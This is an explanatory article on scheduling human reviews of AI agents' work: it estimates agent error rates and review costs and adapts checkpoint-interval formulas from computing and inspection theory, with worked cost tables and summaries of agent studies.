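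Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the agent fails at a constant rate λ on some task, its chance of succeeding twice at length t is (e^(−λt))², which equals its chance of succeeding once at length 2t. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The share of two-hour tasks that the agent solves in both of two attempts should therefore equal the share of four-hour tasks that it solves in one attempt. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching length will be more than four hours, and if the rate rises, it will be less.

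In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the match reliably occurred at more than twice the length. For the frontier models it occurred at roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times the length, which suggests a rising rate. But the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. On the newer suite, nine of ten frontier models gave a clear result below twice the length, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and it can't show whether errors compound within a task or whether tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, and takes responsibility for having checked them.

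An experiment that lengthens the same kind of task avoids some of these problems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 agent runs of this sort. A geometric decline in success, in which every step has the same chance of going wrong, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, the decline was more abrupt, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then failing. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The study compared the geometric curve only with a straight line and a threshold, so it didn't test whether a slowly falling error rate per step would have fitted better.

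The constant rate is thus a reasonable working assumption for one model on one kind of task, but not for a mix of different kinds. A team that writes database migrations and also redesigns web pages needs a separate β for each. The differences can be large. METR found that time horizons on visual computer tasks, where the agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

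### Human hours and agent hours

METR's horizons are in human hours, and β is a rate per agent-hour. Converting between them requires the agent's speed, which METR doesn't publish because it varies with the provider and the setup. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a person and has a 50% horizon of 40 human hours, which is about what has been reported for the newest models. It then has a half-life of ten agent-hours and fails about once per 14 agent-hours. The invented rate of one error per 20 agent-hours is therefore a little optimistic for a very good agent on well-specified tasks.

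This estimate is far too optimistic for much real work. OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks suggest a 50% horizon of about three human hours. At the same speed, four times a human's, that gives a half-life of 45 agent-minutes, or almost one failure per agent-hour. If a manager mistakes the horizon for clock time and lets the agent run for three hours, the agent attempts about twelve hours of human work, and the half-life model puts its chance of success at about 6%.

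Some of the human times are also estimates. Fithian counts expert estimates in place of measured times for 29% of METR's tasks, and for a much higher share of the long ones. Task length also doesn't always determine difficulty. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

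### What one review costs

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, turned scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and edited images. Most of them followed the same four steps: they confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, corrected the error and had the agent redo what followed. The review cost here includes only confirmation, because it happens at every checkpoint. The other three steps happen only when there is an error, so they are part of the cost of errors, which is covered in "Calculating the interval between reviews".

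The fixed time per review, F, is 15 minutes in the invented job. It covers noticing that the episode has ended, fitting the review into the reviewer's day, reopening the task, running the program and signing off a verdict.

The agent has a fixed cost too, because it reads the notes and reopens the files after each handoff. If this takes six minutes, it costs $1 at the invented price, against $25 for the reviewer's fixed time, so the example leaves it out. The restart would matter more if it also made the agent's work worse. *The Intervention Penalty* (2026) proposes this hypothesis, comparing frequent checkpoints to micromanagement, and explores it in a simulation. A simulation can show the effects such a penalty would have, but it can't establish that the penalty occurs in real agents.

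The rest of the review time grows with the amount of work. The reviewer reads the changes, compares them with the instructions and tries out what the agent built. The time this takes is the per-item cost, v, which is 2 minutes per agent-hour in the invented job. Testing has both a fixed part and a part that grows with the work. Starting an existing test suite takes the same effort for one hour of work as for eight, but writing a test for each new function takes longer the more functions there are.

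A task of T agent-hours with a review every k hours has T/k reviews, and each takes F + v·k. The review load is therefore

(T/k) × (F + v·k) = F·T/k + v·T.

The interval k appears only in the fixed part. Halving k doubles the time spent reopening and signing off, but the reading time stays the same, at 80 minutes in the invented job.

| Review interval | Reviews | Fixed time (min) | Load if each review reads only new work (min) | Load if each review rereads everything (min) |
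| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 5 | 75 | 155 | 315 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 600 | 680 | 2,240 |
| 15 minutes | 160 | 2,400 | 2,480 | 8,840 |

At a 15-minute interval, the reviewer works for 41 hours and 20 minutes, longer than the agent does, and costs about $4,133 to check $400 of agent work. The fixed and per-item parts of one review are equal when k = F/v, which is 7.5 agent-hours here. At shorter intervals, the fixed part takes up most of the reviewer's time. But 7.5 hours is not necessarily the right interval, because the formula still leaves out the cost of errors.

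### When reviewers reread

The formula assumes that the reviewer never rereads approved work. If every review covers everything so far, the first covers k hours of work, the second 2k, and so on, and the total reading grows from v·T to v·T·(T/k + 1)/2. The last column of the table uses this expression. Shorter intervals then also increase the reading, so moving from eight-hour to one-hour reviews multiplies the load by about seven instead of about four.

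Reviewers have reasons to reread earlier work, since a change in hour 30 can break something that was correct in hour 3, and a reviewer who has forgotten the design can't judge the new work. Zhou and colleagues found that people dealt with an agent's errors by going through the history from beginning to end. Most of those reviews came at the end of a task, though, so we can't tell from them how much people would reread at a checkpoint halfway through when nothing looked wrong.

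Most teams probably fall between the two columns. If each review rereads a tenth of the earlier work, the load is 171 minutes at an eight-hour interval and 836 minutes at a one-hour interval, not much above the load without rereading. A handoff that lists what changed since the last approval and which earlier parts the changes affect lets the reviewer reread a tenth instead of everything.

### Review size, speed and switching

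A constant v also assumes that a reviewer reads the eighth hour of work as carefully as the first. The best-known measurement of this is from 2006, when Smart Bear, a company that sold code-review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, all of code written by people. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more than a few hundred lines to review or read faster than roughly 500 lines an hour. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the large, quick reviews may have found few because there were few to find. But the company's advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time is still widely repeated.

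Those speeds make the invented v of two minutes per agent-hour look very low. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 17 lines in two minutes, and agents write far more than that in an hour. During the port of Bun, agents added about 3,800 lines an hour, which would take one person nearly eight hours to read. A reviewer who spends two minutes on an agent-hour is reading a summary, the test results and a few selected changes. If the agent wrote 200 lines an hour and the reviewer read all of them at 500 lines an hour, v would be 24 minutes. The review load would then be 1,035 minutes at an eight-hour interval and 1,560 at a one-hour interval, so reviewing eight times as often would increase the load by only about half. The argument against frequent reviews is strongest when the reviewer doesn't read everything.

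The evidence for AI-written code is weaker than it should be. TechRadar's article by the Gearset executive cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, in which 38% of developers said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure review time or the number of errors caught. Still, it suggests that a team shouldn't base v on its experience with human code.

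Better agents may not reduce the effort per review either. METR expects an agent that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take a person longer.

Estimates of the time lost to switching between tasks may also miss part of the effect on reviewers. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Gloria Mark and colleagues, people who were interrupted while answering email finished faster than those who were not, and did the work about as well, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. The minutes a reviewer logs may therefore not reflect the full effect of an interruption. Email is also much easier to return to than a half-finished design, so the experiment probably understates the effect on programmers. The 15 minutes in the example includes the reviewer's return to the agent's task, but not her return to her own work afterwards. A team has to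 record both to measure the full time a review takes. "Staffing the checkpoints" covers how tired she is by the tenth review of the day.

### Logging F, v and β

A team can estimate F and v from a record of its reviews. For each review, the team needs the agent-hours under review, taken from the run logs, and the minutes the reviewer spent confirming the work. Time spent on diagnosis, correction and redoing goes in separate columns. The count of minutes should start when the reviewer stops her other work. The team can check its record against METR's list of what to time when measuring how much AI speeds people up, which includes prompting, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code by hand. METR suggests using tool logs or screen recordings, which are more reliable than asking people at the end of the week.

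The reviews have to cover different amounts of work. If every review covers four agent-hours, the data show how long a four-hour review takes but can't separate the fixed part from the rest. If reviews of two agent-hours take 19 minutes on average and reviews of eight take 31, the extra six hours add 12 minutes, so v is 2 minutes per agent-hour and F is 19 − 4 = 15 minutes. With more data, a straight line fitted through all the reviews gives F as its intercept and v as its slope. Assigning the intervals at random for a few weeks is best, because if people check risky work sooner, the reviews that cover less work will be the difficult ones and F will look larger than it is.

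β is the number of errors divided by the agent-hours, and small counts make it uncertain. Twelve errors in 240 agent-hours give one per 20 hours, but if errors occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about one per 11 hours to one per 39. The count should include runs that the agent abandoned. It should include errors that the automatic tests missed, since METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. It should also include errors that turn up after approval.

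Reviewers miss some errors, and having two people independently review the same sample of work makes it possible to estimate how many. If one finds nine errors, the other finds eight, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, one more than the eleven they found between them. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to see, as a subtle mistake in plausible code may be.

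To check whether the error rate is constant, the team can record the hour of the run in which the agent made each error and when the reviewer found it. If errors cluster in the first half hour of every episode, restarts are adding errors that F doesn't include. Running a sample of tasks twice helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. The two runs should start on different days, since a server fault can spoil both if they run together. The team shouldn't drop tasks that always succeed or always fail, because Zhao found in simulations that doing so biases the estimate. The team has to start a new log for each new kind of task and whenever it changes the model.

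## Calculating the interval between reviews

A team that has measured F, v and β can calculate the review interval that minimizes the total time spent on review and rework. Computer operators worked through the same trade-off fifty years ago when deciding how often to save the state of a long job, and engineers who inspect machinery had done so before them. Their formulas apply to agents with one correction, which shortens the interval by almost a third.

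### Saving a computer's work

A job that runs for days will probably crash at some point, and without a saved copy it has to start again from the beginning. Operators therefore save the job's state at intervals. They call each saved copy a checkpoint, although no person reviews it. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (September 1974), Young complained that operators chose the interval by rules of thumb with little justification, and offered a formula instead.

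Suppose that saving takes C hours and that crashes come at random, one every M hours on average. An operator who saves every k hours spends C/k hours on saving for each hour of work. Each crash destroys whatever the job did since the last save, which is half an interval on average, so crashes cost about k/(2M) hours for each hour of work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes the best interval as the one at which these two losses are equal, and setting C/k = k/(2M) gives Young's rule:

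k = √(2·C·M).

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average loss is half an interval whatever the statistical pattern of the crashes, so the rule is a reasonable approximation even when they are not purely random. Young noted that failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't, but he treated them as random. His example was an IBM 360/50 that ran 144 hours a week, with an average of two jobs at a time, and had 19.5 failures a week, or one per 14.7 hours of job time. Saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

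Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) also accounts for the time a job needs to restart after a crash and for further crashes during the restart. In this model, restart time makes the run longer but doesn't change the best interval. Daly found that Young's rule works well only when crashes are rare. For a job that takes five minutes to save and crashes once a day, Young's rule gives 120 minutes and Daly's gives 117. If the job crashes every 15 minutes, they give 12 and 9 minutes.

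Daly's simplest formula, which is close to Young's, lengthens the run by at most 4.4% compared with the best interval, provided the operator switches to an interval of M once saving takes more than about half of M. A slightly wrong interval therefore does little harm, and this is also true for agents. The rule is still in use. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) derived it again at the chip company NVIDIA for large data centres. They found that maximising the share of usable time gives almost the same interval, as long as saving is much quicker than recovering and failures are rare.

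### Inspecting a machine that fails silently

Young assumed that the operator notices a crash more or less when it happens. But an agent that misreads a specification carries on working, and nobody knows until someone checks. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a model of this situation in 1963, for equipment whose failure only an inspection can reveal, such as a fire alarm. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) sets out the model, in which each inspection has a fixed cost and so does each hour between a failure and its discovery. The best schedule minimises the expected total cost up to the inspection that finds the failure.

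Barlow and his colleagues' algorithm schedules the first inspection for when the expected cost of undiscovered failure reaches the cost of one inspection. It calculates the time of each later inspection from the times of the ones before it. If the gaps between inspections start to grow, the first inspection was too late, and if a gap becomes negative, the first inspection was too early. In either case, the user adjusts the first inspection and recalculates the rest.

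A simpler method treats inspections as a continuous flow at some hourly rate. If the equipment fails at a constant rate λ, an inspection costs i, and an hour of undiscovered failure costs d, the method gives an interval of √(2i/(λd)). This has the same form as Young's rule, and for a similar reason: a failure stays undiscovered for half an interval on average, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also derives. In a numerical example with a rising failure rate, Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal schedule with three simpler ones, and the worst of these cost less than half a percent more than the optimum. They recommended using whichever was easiest. When the failure rate changes with age, the intervals should change too (see "Placing checkpoints unevenly along a task").

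### The expected cost of a chain

The inspection model stops when someone finds the failure, but a chain has to go on until the work is finished. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a rule for this case. Each step in their chain is one call to a language model and has a fixed probability of going wrong. A verifier checks the work after every k steps. If it finds an error, the agent goes back to the last accepted checkpoint and repeats all k steps.

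The same derivation works in agent-hours. An episode of k hours contains no error with probability e^(−βk). If the reviewer catches every error and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the agent needs e^(βk) attempts on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each attempt costs a·k in agent time and F + v·k in review time, and the chain has T/k episodes. The expected cost is therefore

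(T/k) × ((a + v)·k + F) × e^(βk).

To find the interval that minimises this, let c = F/(a + v), which is the fixed review cost measured in hours of agent work and the reading that goes with it. Dividing the cost by T·(a + v), which doesn't depend on k, leaves (1 + c/k)·e^(βk). The logarithm of this expression has the slope β − c/(k(k + c)), which is zero when k² + c·k = c/β. The positive solution is

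k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c).

The slope is negative below k* and positive above it, so k* is the only minimum. Zhao and colleagues used AI tools to search for proofs and say they checked the results. This proof is short enough to check by hand.

In the invented 40-hour job, a + v is $13.33 per agent-hour and c is 1.875 hours, so k* is about 5.3 hours. Eight five-hour episodes are a convenient approximation and cost about $942.

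| Review interval (hours) | Episodes | Attempts per episode | Cost without errors | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 1.05 | $1,533 | $1,612 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.11 | $1,033 | $1,142 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.22 | $783 | $957 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.28 | $733 | $942 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.49 | $658 | $982 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.65 | $633 | $1,044 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.72 | $583 | $1,586 |
| 40 | 1 | 7.39 | $558 | $4,126 |

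Review intervals between four and eight hours differ in cost by only about 4%, but reviewing only at the end costs far more, because the agent would need more than seven attempts on average to get through all 40 hours without an error. With a five-hour interval, the reviewer does about ten reviews instead of eight, because some episodes need a second review, and spends about 4 hours 17 minutes on them.

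A manager can also check an interval without the formula. At k*, the fixed cost's share of the bill for one attempt equals the expected number of errors in the episode, which follows from rearranging k² + c·k = c/β. In the example, both are 0.26. Eight-hour episodes are too long because the expected number of errors is 0.4, which is more than the fixed cost's share of 0.19. Two-hour episodes are too short because the expected number of errors is 0.1, which is less than the fixed cost's share of 0.48.

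### Why the factor of two drops out

When c is small compared with the time between errors, k* is close to √(c/β). Young's rule gives √(2c/β) for the same quantities, which is 41% longer. In the example, Young's rule gives 8.7 hours, and a manager who followed it would pay about $1,000 instead of $941.

The difference comes from when people find out about the failure. In Young's model, a crash stops the job, so the job loses only the work since the last save, which averages half an interval. An agent's error happens, on average, about halfway through the episode, and the agent keeps building on it until the end. When the reviewer rejects the episode, a whole interval of work is lost. The two losses therefore become c/k and β·k, and setting them equal gives √(c/β). Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation and point out that research on silent computer errors had already reached this result.

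*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* finds that Young's formula still holds as an approximation however long detection takes. In that paper's model, the delay doesn't depend on the interval between saves, so it adds the same amount to the cost of every error. In a chain, the reviewer finds the error at the next checkpoint, so a longer interval also means a longer delay. Saxena and colleagues add that when detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long as the delay.

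The factor of two returns if the agent can redo only the work that follows the error. This requires versions saved during the episode, which version-control tools can provide, and a reviewer who can tell where the error began. Under the same assumptions as before, the best interval in the invented job rises to about eight hours, and the expected cost falls to about $800, not counting the time the reviewer spends locating errors. The chain has two errors on average, so finding the start of each is worth about $70, the price of roughly 40 minutes of her time. The engineer in the invoicing example found and corrected the currency mistake in 20 minutes, so she was right not to have the agent repeat the whole episode.

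### Fixed costs and reading costs

Suppose starting and finishing a review took no time, so that F is zero and only the reading takes time. The expected cost is then T·(a + v)·e^(βk), which rises with k for any error rate above zero, so the best interval is the shortest one possible. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent should have every step checked when the verifier's price is proportional to the number of steps it checks.

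Reading accepted work takes the same total time at any interval, so the interval changes reading time only through rejected work, and shorter episodes leave less of that to read. In this model, the fixed time each review takes is the only reason to let an agent run for hours between reviews.

When there is a fixed cost, a higher reading cost still shortens the best interval. In the formula, v appears only in c = F/(a + v), so a larger v reduces both c and k*. A rejected episode wastes the reviewer's reading time as well as the agent's time, so slower reading makes each rejection more expensive. In the example, k* would be 5.9 hours instead of 5.3 if reading took no time. If the reviewer read every line, at the 24 minutes per agent-hour estimated in the previous section, k* would be 2.9 hours and the job would cost about $2,700.

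The common argument that episodes should be long because reviewing takes a lot of time holds if most of that time is spent reopening the task and signing off. If most of it is spent reading, the reviewer should review more often.

Before changing the interval, a team should therefore time the two parts of a review separately, as "Measuring the agent's error rate and the cost of a review" describes. A team that knows only that an average review takes 25 minutes could treat all of that time as fixed. In the invented job, that would put k* at 7.3 hours, about two hours too long.

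### Cheaper agents, better agents and uncertain error rates

Agent prices and error rates both affect k*. If agent time were free, c would be F/v = 7.5 hours and k* would be about 9 hours, still limited because the reviewer would have to read the rejected work. If the agent made a quarter as many errors at the original price, k* would roughly double to about 11 hours, because the interval grows approximately with the square root of the time between errors. Either interval may exceed a safety cap, and "What a safety cap on episode length costs" covers what the manager then pays.

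A team rarely knows β well. Twelve errors in 240 agent-hours, the count used in the previous section, are compatible with anything from one error per 11 hours to one per 39. The corresponding values of k* are 3.7 and 7.7 hours, but a team that chose five hours would pay only about 3% more than the minimum at either end. The expected cost itself still varies widely with β. At five hours, it is $834 if the agent makes one error per 39 hours and $1,155 if it makes one per 11.

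The formula also leaves out the time the reviewer spends finding and describing an error before sending the work back. If that time costs $50 per rejection, the total cost at five hours rises by about $114, but k* falls by only about ten minutes. Daly's restart time has a similar effect, because the number of errors, and so the cost of handling them, depends only slightly on the interval.

A more doubtful assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths. An agent that fails an episode because it cannot do the task will fail again until someone changes its instructions or does the work, so the average of e^(βk) attempts means little for that episode. Zhao and colleagues show that errors don't have to be independent for the formula to be useful. If the error rate always stays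 between two known bounds, including after a rejection, the expected cost stays between the costs calculated from those bounds. But when the agent cannot do a task, its error rate has no useful upper bound.

Checks within the episode can lower the error rate that the reviewer faces. In one of the paper's calculations, the agent gets 5% of steps wrong and a full check of a segment uses as much compute as two steps. With full checks alone, the best interval between them is about five steps, and the chain uses the equivalent of 1.81 calls per step. A lighter check after every step, using a fifth of the step's compute, catches 99% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. With both kinds of check, the full check can run every 51 steps, and the chain uses the equivalent of 1.41 calls per step.

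### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the checkpoint rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic. In each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of the steps wrong in calibration runs, so the researchers forecast that 44.8% of unchecked chains would end with the right answer. Of 100 new chains, 51 did.

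They then counted each check of a segment as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls and compared intervals. They forecast that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would give the lowest total, and the same intervals had the lowest totals in the measurements. The forecast number of attempts per segment was also close to the measured number, at 1.22 against 1.21 for four steps and 2.23 against 2.08 for 16. When a check counted as one call, a chain checked every four steps was forecast to use the equivalent of 24.4 calls and actually used 24.2.

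The agreement at the highest price is weaker evidence than it looks. At that price, the formula puts the minimum cost at about 11.6 steps, which doesn't divide a 16-step chain evenly. The forecast costs at 8 and 16 steps differ by less than 1%, so either interval could easily have had the lower measured cost.

In a second test, the researchers fixed their method for choosing a policy before they looked at the new data. The candidates included running the chain unchecked, taking a vote among repeated answers, checking each step, checking whole segments, and combining step and segment checks. They wanted the policy that used the fewest model calls while failing on no more than 10% of chains, counting each check as 0.874 of a call. This method led them to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, that policy used the fewest calls of any that met the target, with one failure and an average of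 25.2 calls, as forecast.

The verifier in these tests was a computer program, not a person. It knew the constants, combined those of a whole segment into one formula, and calculated the correct answer. It could not overlook an error, it had no files to reopen, and the researchers assigned its prices. Zhao and colleagues accordingly limit their claim from the second test to the choice of policy when such a check is available. The tests support the arithmetic of repeated attempts when the error rate is known and the check is perfect, but they provide no evidence about how long people take to review an agent's work or how much they miss.

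The error rate was also much higher at some points in a chain than at others, and Zhao and colleagues say that a single rate doesn't describe their data. The average cost was still close to the forecast. A manager with one estimate of β might therefore predict the total cost fairly well but not which episodes will fail.

In a separate experiment, the model checked its own work. Astra attempted 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems in several ways. It got all 70 chains completely right when it worked step by step, received only the information each step needed, and had a check after every step. It got 64 right when it answered each chain in one call, and 65 when it worked step by step with the full history and no check. The single call used the least input, at 1,311 tokens (fragments of text) per chain, compared with 3,217 with checking and 35,124 with the full history. The checked chains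 differed from the others in more than one way, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the checks.

### When reviewers miss errors

So far the reviewer has caught every error. Suppose instead that she misses 30% of the episodes that contain one, whatever their length. If p = e^(−βk) is the chance that an episode is right and m is the chance that she accepts a wrong one, then an accepted episode is wrong with probability

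q = m(1 − p) / (p + m(1 − p)).

The denominator is the chance that she accepts an attempt at all. Zhao and colleagues derive this formula for an imperfect check of a single step, and here it is applied to a whole episode. The chance that a chain ends with at least one undetected error is 1 − (1 − q)^(T/k).

With five-hour episodes in the invented job, p is 78% and q is 7.9%, so about 48% of finished chains contain an error. With one-hour episodes, q falls to 1.5%, but the chain has 40 episodes, so about 46% of finished chains still contain an error. Even shorter episodes would not bring this below 45%, because the agent makes two errors on average in 40 hours of work, each error gets one review, and the reviewer lets 30% of them through. Short episodes reduce the work that a detected error spoils, but they hardly change the number of errors that escape review.

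Reviewing chains is still much better than not reviewing them, since 86% would contain an error if nobody checked. But moving to hourly reviews would be very poor value, because it would raise the expected cost from about $868 to $1,588 and prevent an error in only about 2% of chains.

The $868 is less than the $942 the same chain costs with a perfect reviewer, because a reviewer who misses errors sends less work back. She appears cheaper until a customer finds what she missed. A team that compares reviewers or intervals only by the cost of the chain will therefore favour the ones that let errors through.

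The result changes if reviewers catch a larger share of errors in smaller reviews. They may, since reviewers in the Cisco analysis described in the previous section found fewer defects per line in large reviews. If the reviewer missed 30% of bad episodes at five hours but only 10% at one hour, hourly reviews would leave errors in about 18% of chains, at a cost of about $1,600. A manager who expects this benefit has to measure it, for example by planting known errors in episodes of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers find.

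A second reviewer could achieve as much for less. If two people review every five-hour episode, each independently misses 30% of the bad ones, and the agent redoes any episode that either rejects, then 9% of bad episodes get past both. About 18% of chains would then contain an error, and the expected cost would be about $1,335.

This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss different errors. If the 30% are errors that nobody would notice, such as a plausible misreading of the specification, the second reviewer adds about $394 to the bill and finds nothing new. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to cases where some wrong answers are harder to spot than others, and find that repeated checks may then help much less than the simple formula suggests. The extension is justified because Astra's own checks accepted naturally wrong answers at a different rate from answers the researchers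 had deliberately corrupted. For the same reason, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the agent's own.

Reviewers can also reject good work by mistake. If the reviewer rejects 10% of correct episodes at every length and catches all the bad ones, the expected cost rises by 11%, from $942 to about $1,046. The best interval stays the same because the extra attempts raise the cost at every interval by the same proportion.

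All these figures assume that an error gets only one review. In the inspection models, a later inspection can find a failure that an earlier one missed. Kaio and Osaki work out the best schedule when each inspection misses 10% of failures and never raises a false alarm. In their example, the first inspection should come after 15.1 time units and the later ones every 13.4. The later gaps are shorter because the equipment may already have failed despite a clean result. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for the more general problem, in which inspections also take time and failures can follow any statistical pattern.

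Short intervals would reduce escaped errors considerably if reviewers could also catch errors from earlier episodes. Suppose every review had a 70% chance of finding any error made so far. Roughly one chain in eight would end with an error if episodes lasted five hours, and roughly one in fifty if they lasted one hour, because almost every error would go through many reviews before the end. However, the reviewer would have to reread everything each time, which at hourly intervals takes over 37 hours in the invented job, or about $3,700 of her time. For most teams, this is only practical if something cheaper than a person does the rereading, such as a test suite that runs on the whole program at every checkpoint.

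## Placing checkpoints unevenly along a task

The formula in "Calculating the interval between reviews" gave the invented job a review about every five hours. It assumes that an error is as likely in hour 3 as in hour 33, and that both hours take equally long to review. Few real chains meet both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates differ from one part of a chain to another, and reviews get longer if the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. Of two methods published in 2026 to deal with these problems, one puts checks where errors are likely and the other puts them where reviewing takes less time.

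### The cost of finding an error late

Zhou and colleagues based their method on watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. In 35 of the 40 trials, the person went from confirming the result to looking for an error, and in 33 they corrected the agent. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. Some agents let users take control at any moment, but six people said this still left them unsure when to look.

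The model calculates the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. A task has N steps, and the agent gets step m right with probability p_m. After a wrong step, everything that follows is wrong too. At a checkpoint, the person spends time c confirming the latest state. If it is wrong, she goes back to the last step she verified and inspects the following steps one at a time, spending time d on each, until she reaches the first error. The agent then redoes that step and everything after it up to the checkpoint, taking time r per step.

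Let V(i) be the expected time still to come once she has verified step i, if she chooses all later checks well. If she checks next after step j, the expected time is

E(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i)·d + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, and Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(i) is the smallest E(i, j) over all possible j. The last term in the brackets is V(m − 1) because finding an error at step m verifies everything before it, and the corrected step can still go wrong with the same probability as before. The time she spends telling the agent what to fix is missing on purpose. She has to correct every error whatever the schedule, so that time doesn't affect where the checks should go.

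The solution starts at the last step and works backwards. Nothing remains after that step, so V(N) is zero. The equation for V(N − 1) contains only V(N) and V(N − 1) itself, and each earlier value can be computed from the later ones alone.

### Five steps, two of them weak

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, where confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. The check takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance that it leads to one inspection, one redo and a return to step 4, so V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 = 1.53. From step 3, the person can check after step 4, for which the equation gives 2.96, or go straight to step 5, for which it gives 2.39. V(3) is the smaller value, 2.39. The rest of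 the table is calculated the same way.

| Last verified step | Next check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best plan is to check after step 2, when both weak steps are done, and then after step 5. It takes 7.5 units on average, not counting the agent's first pass through the steps. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The row for step 1 matters only if the first check finds an error in step 2, because step 1 is then the last step the person has verified.

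Zhou and colleagues' schedule for this example has another check after step 3. By their own printed equation and stated unit costs, it takes 8.0 units. The difference is small, but anyone implementing the method should test their program on this example.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community monitor simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or cooked in the video game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. The researchers fixed the step times and copied the errors from real agent failures. Each person monitored each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, plus one task without an error.

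The average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had to think only about the most recent steps. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

This is good evidence for checking before the end, but it doesn't test uneven placement. The schedules were compared only with a check at the end, and the researchers gave every step of a task the same success rate, so there were no weak steps to target. Equally spaced checks might have done just as well.

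The paired tasks all contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues used, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs a check before the end only adds time. However, first errors would occur more often in early steps than in late ones, which favours intermediate checks. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Participants also waited while the agent ran, so its running time, 78% of the average trial, counted as their own time. A reviewer of a 40-hour job would do other work meanwhile. A redo would take little of her time, and every check would add a fixed amount of work. Both are reasons for fewer checks than the study would suggest.

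The model also treats a check as certain to find an error. People in the first study missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, all in Overcooked, they noticed that the result was wrong but skipped the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct it later. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in the displayed steps of an agent's work. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

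### How many checks, and where

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations to separate the effect of the number of checks from the effect of their position. They turned each step into a checkpoint at random with a fixed probability and simulated 5,000 runs for each setting. As they raised the probability until almost every step had a check, the average time fell and then rose. The model's schedule used as many checks as the best random setting and took slightly less time in all three kinds of task. So most of the gain came from the number of checks, even though random placement is a weak baseline that sometimes puts two checks side by side.

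The right number of checks depends mostly on the agent's reliability. In a 16-step image-editing task with 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one, the model placed a check at nearly every step when the success rate per step was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly once the rate passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. In another simulation, the agent's success rate per step was 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the rest, and the model concentrated its checks in the less reliable middle steps.

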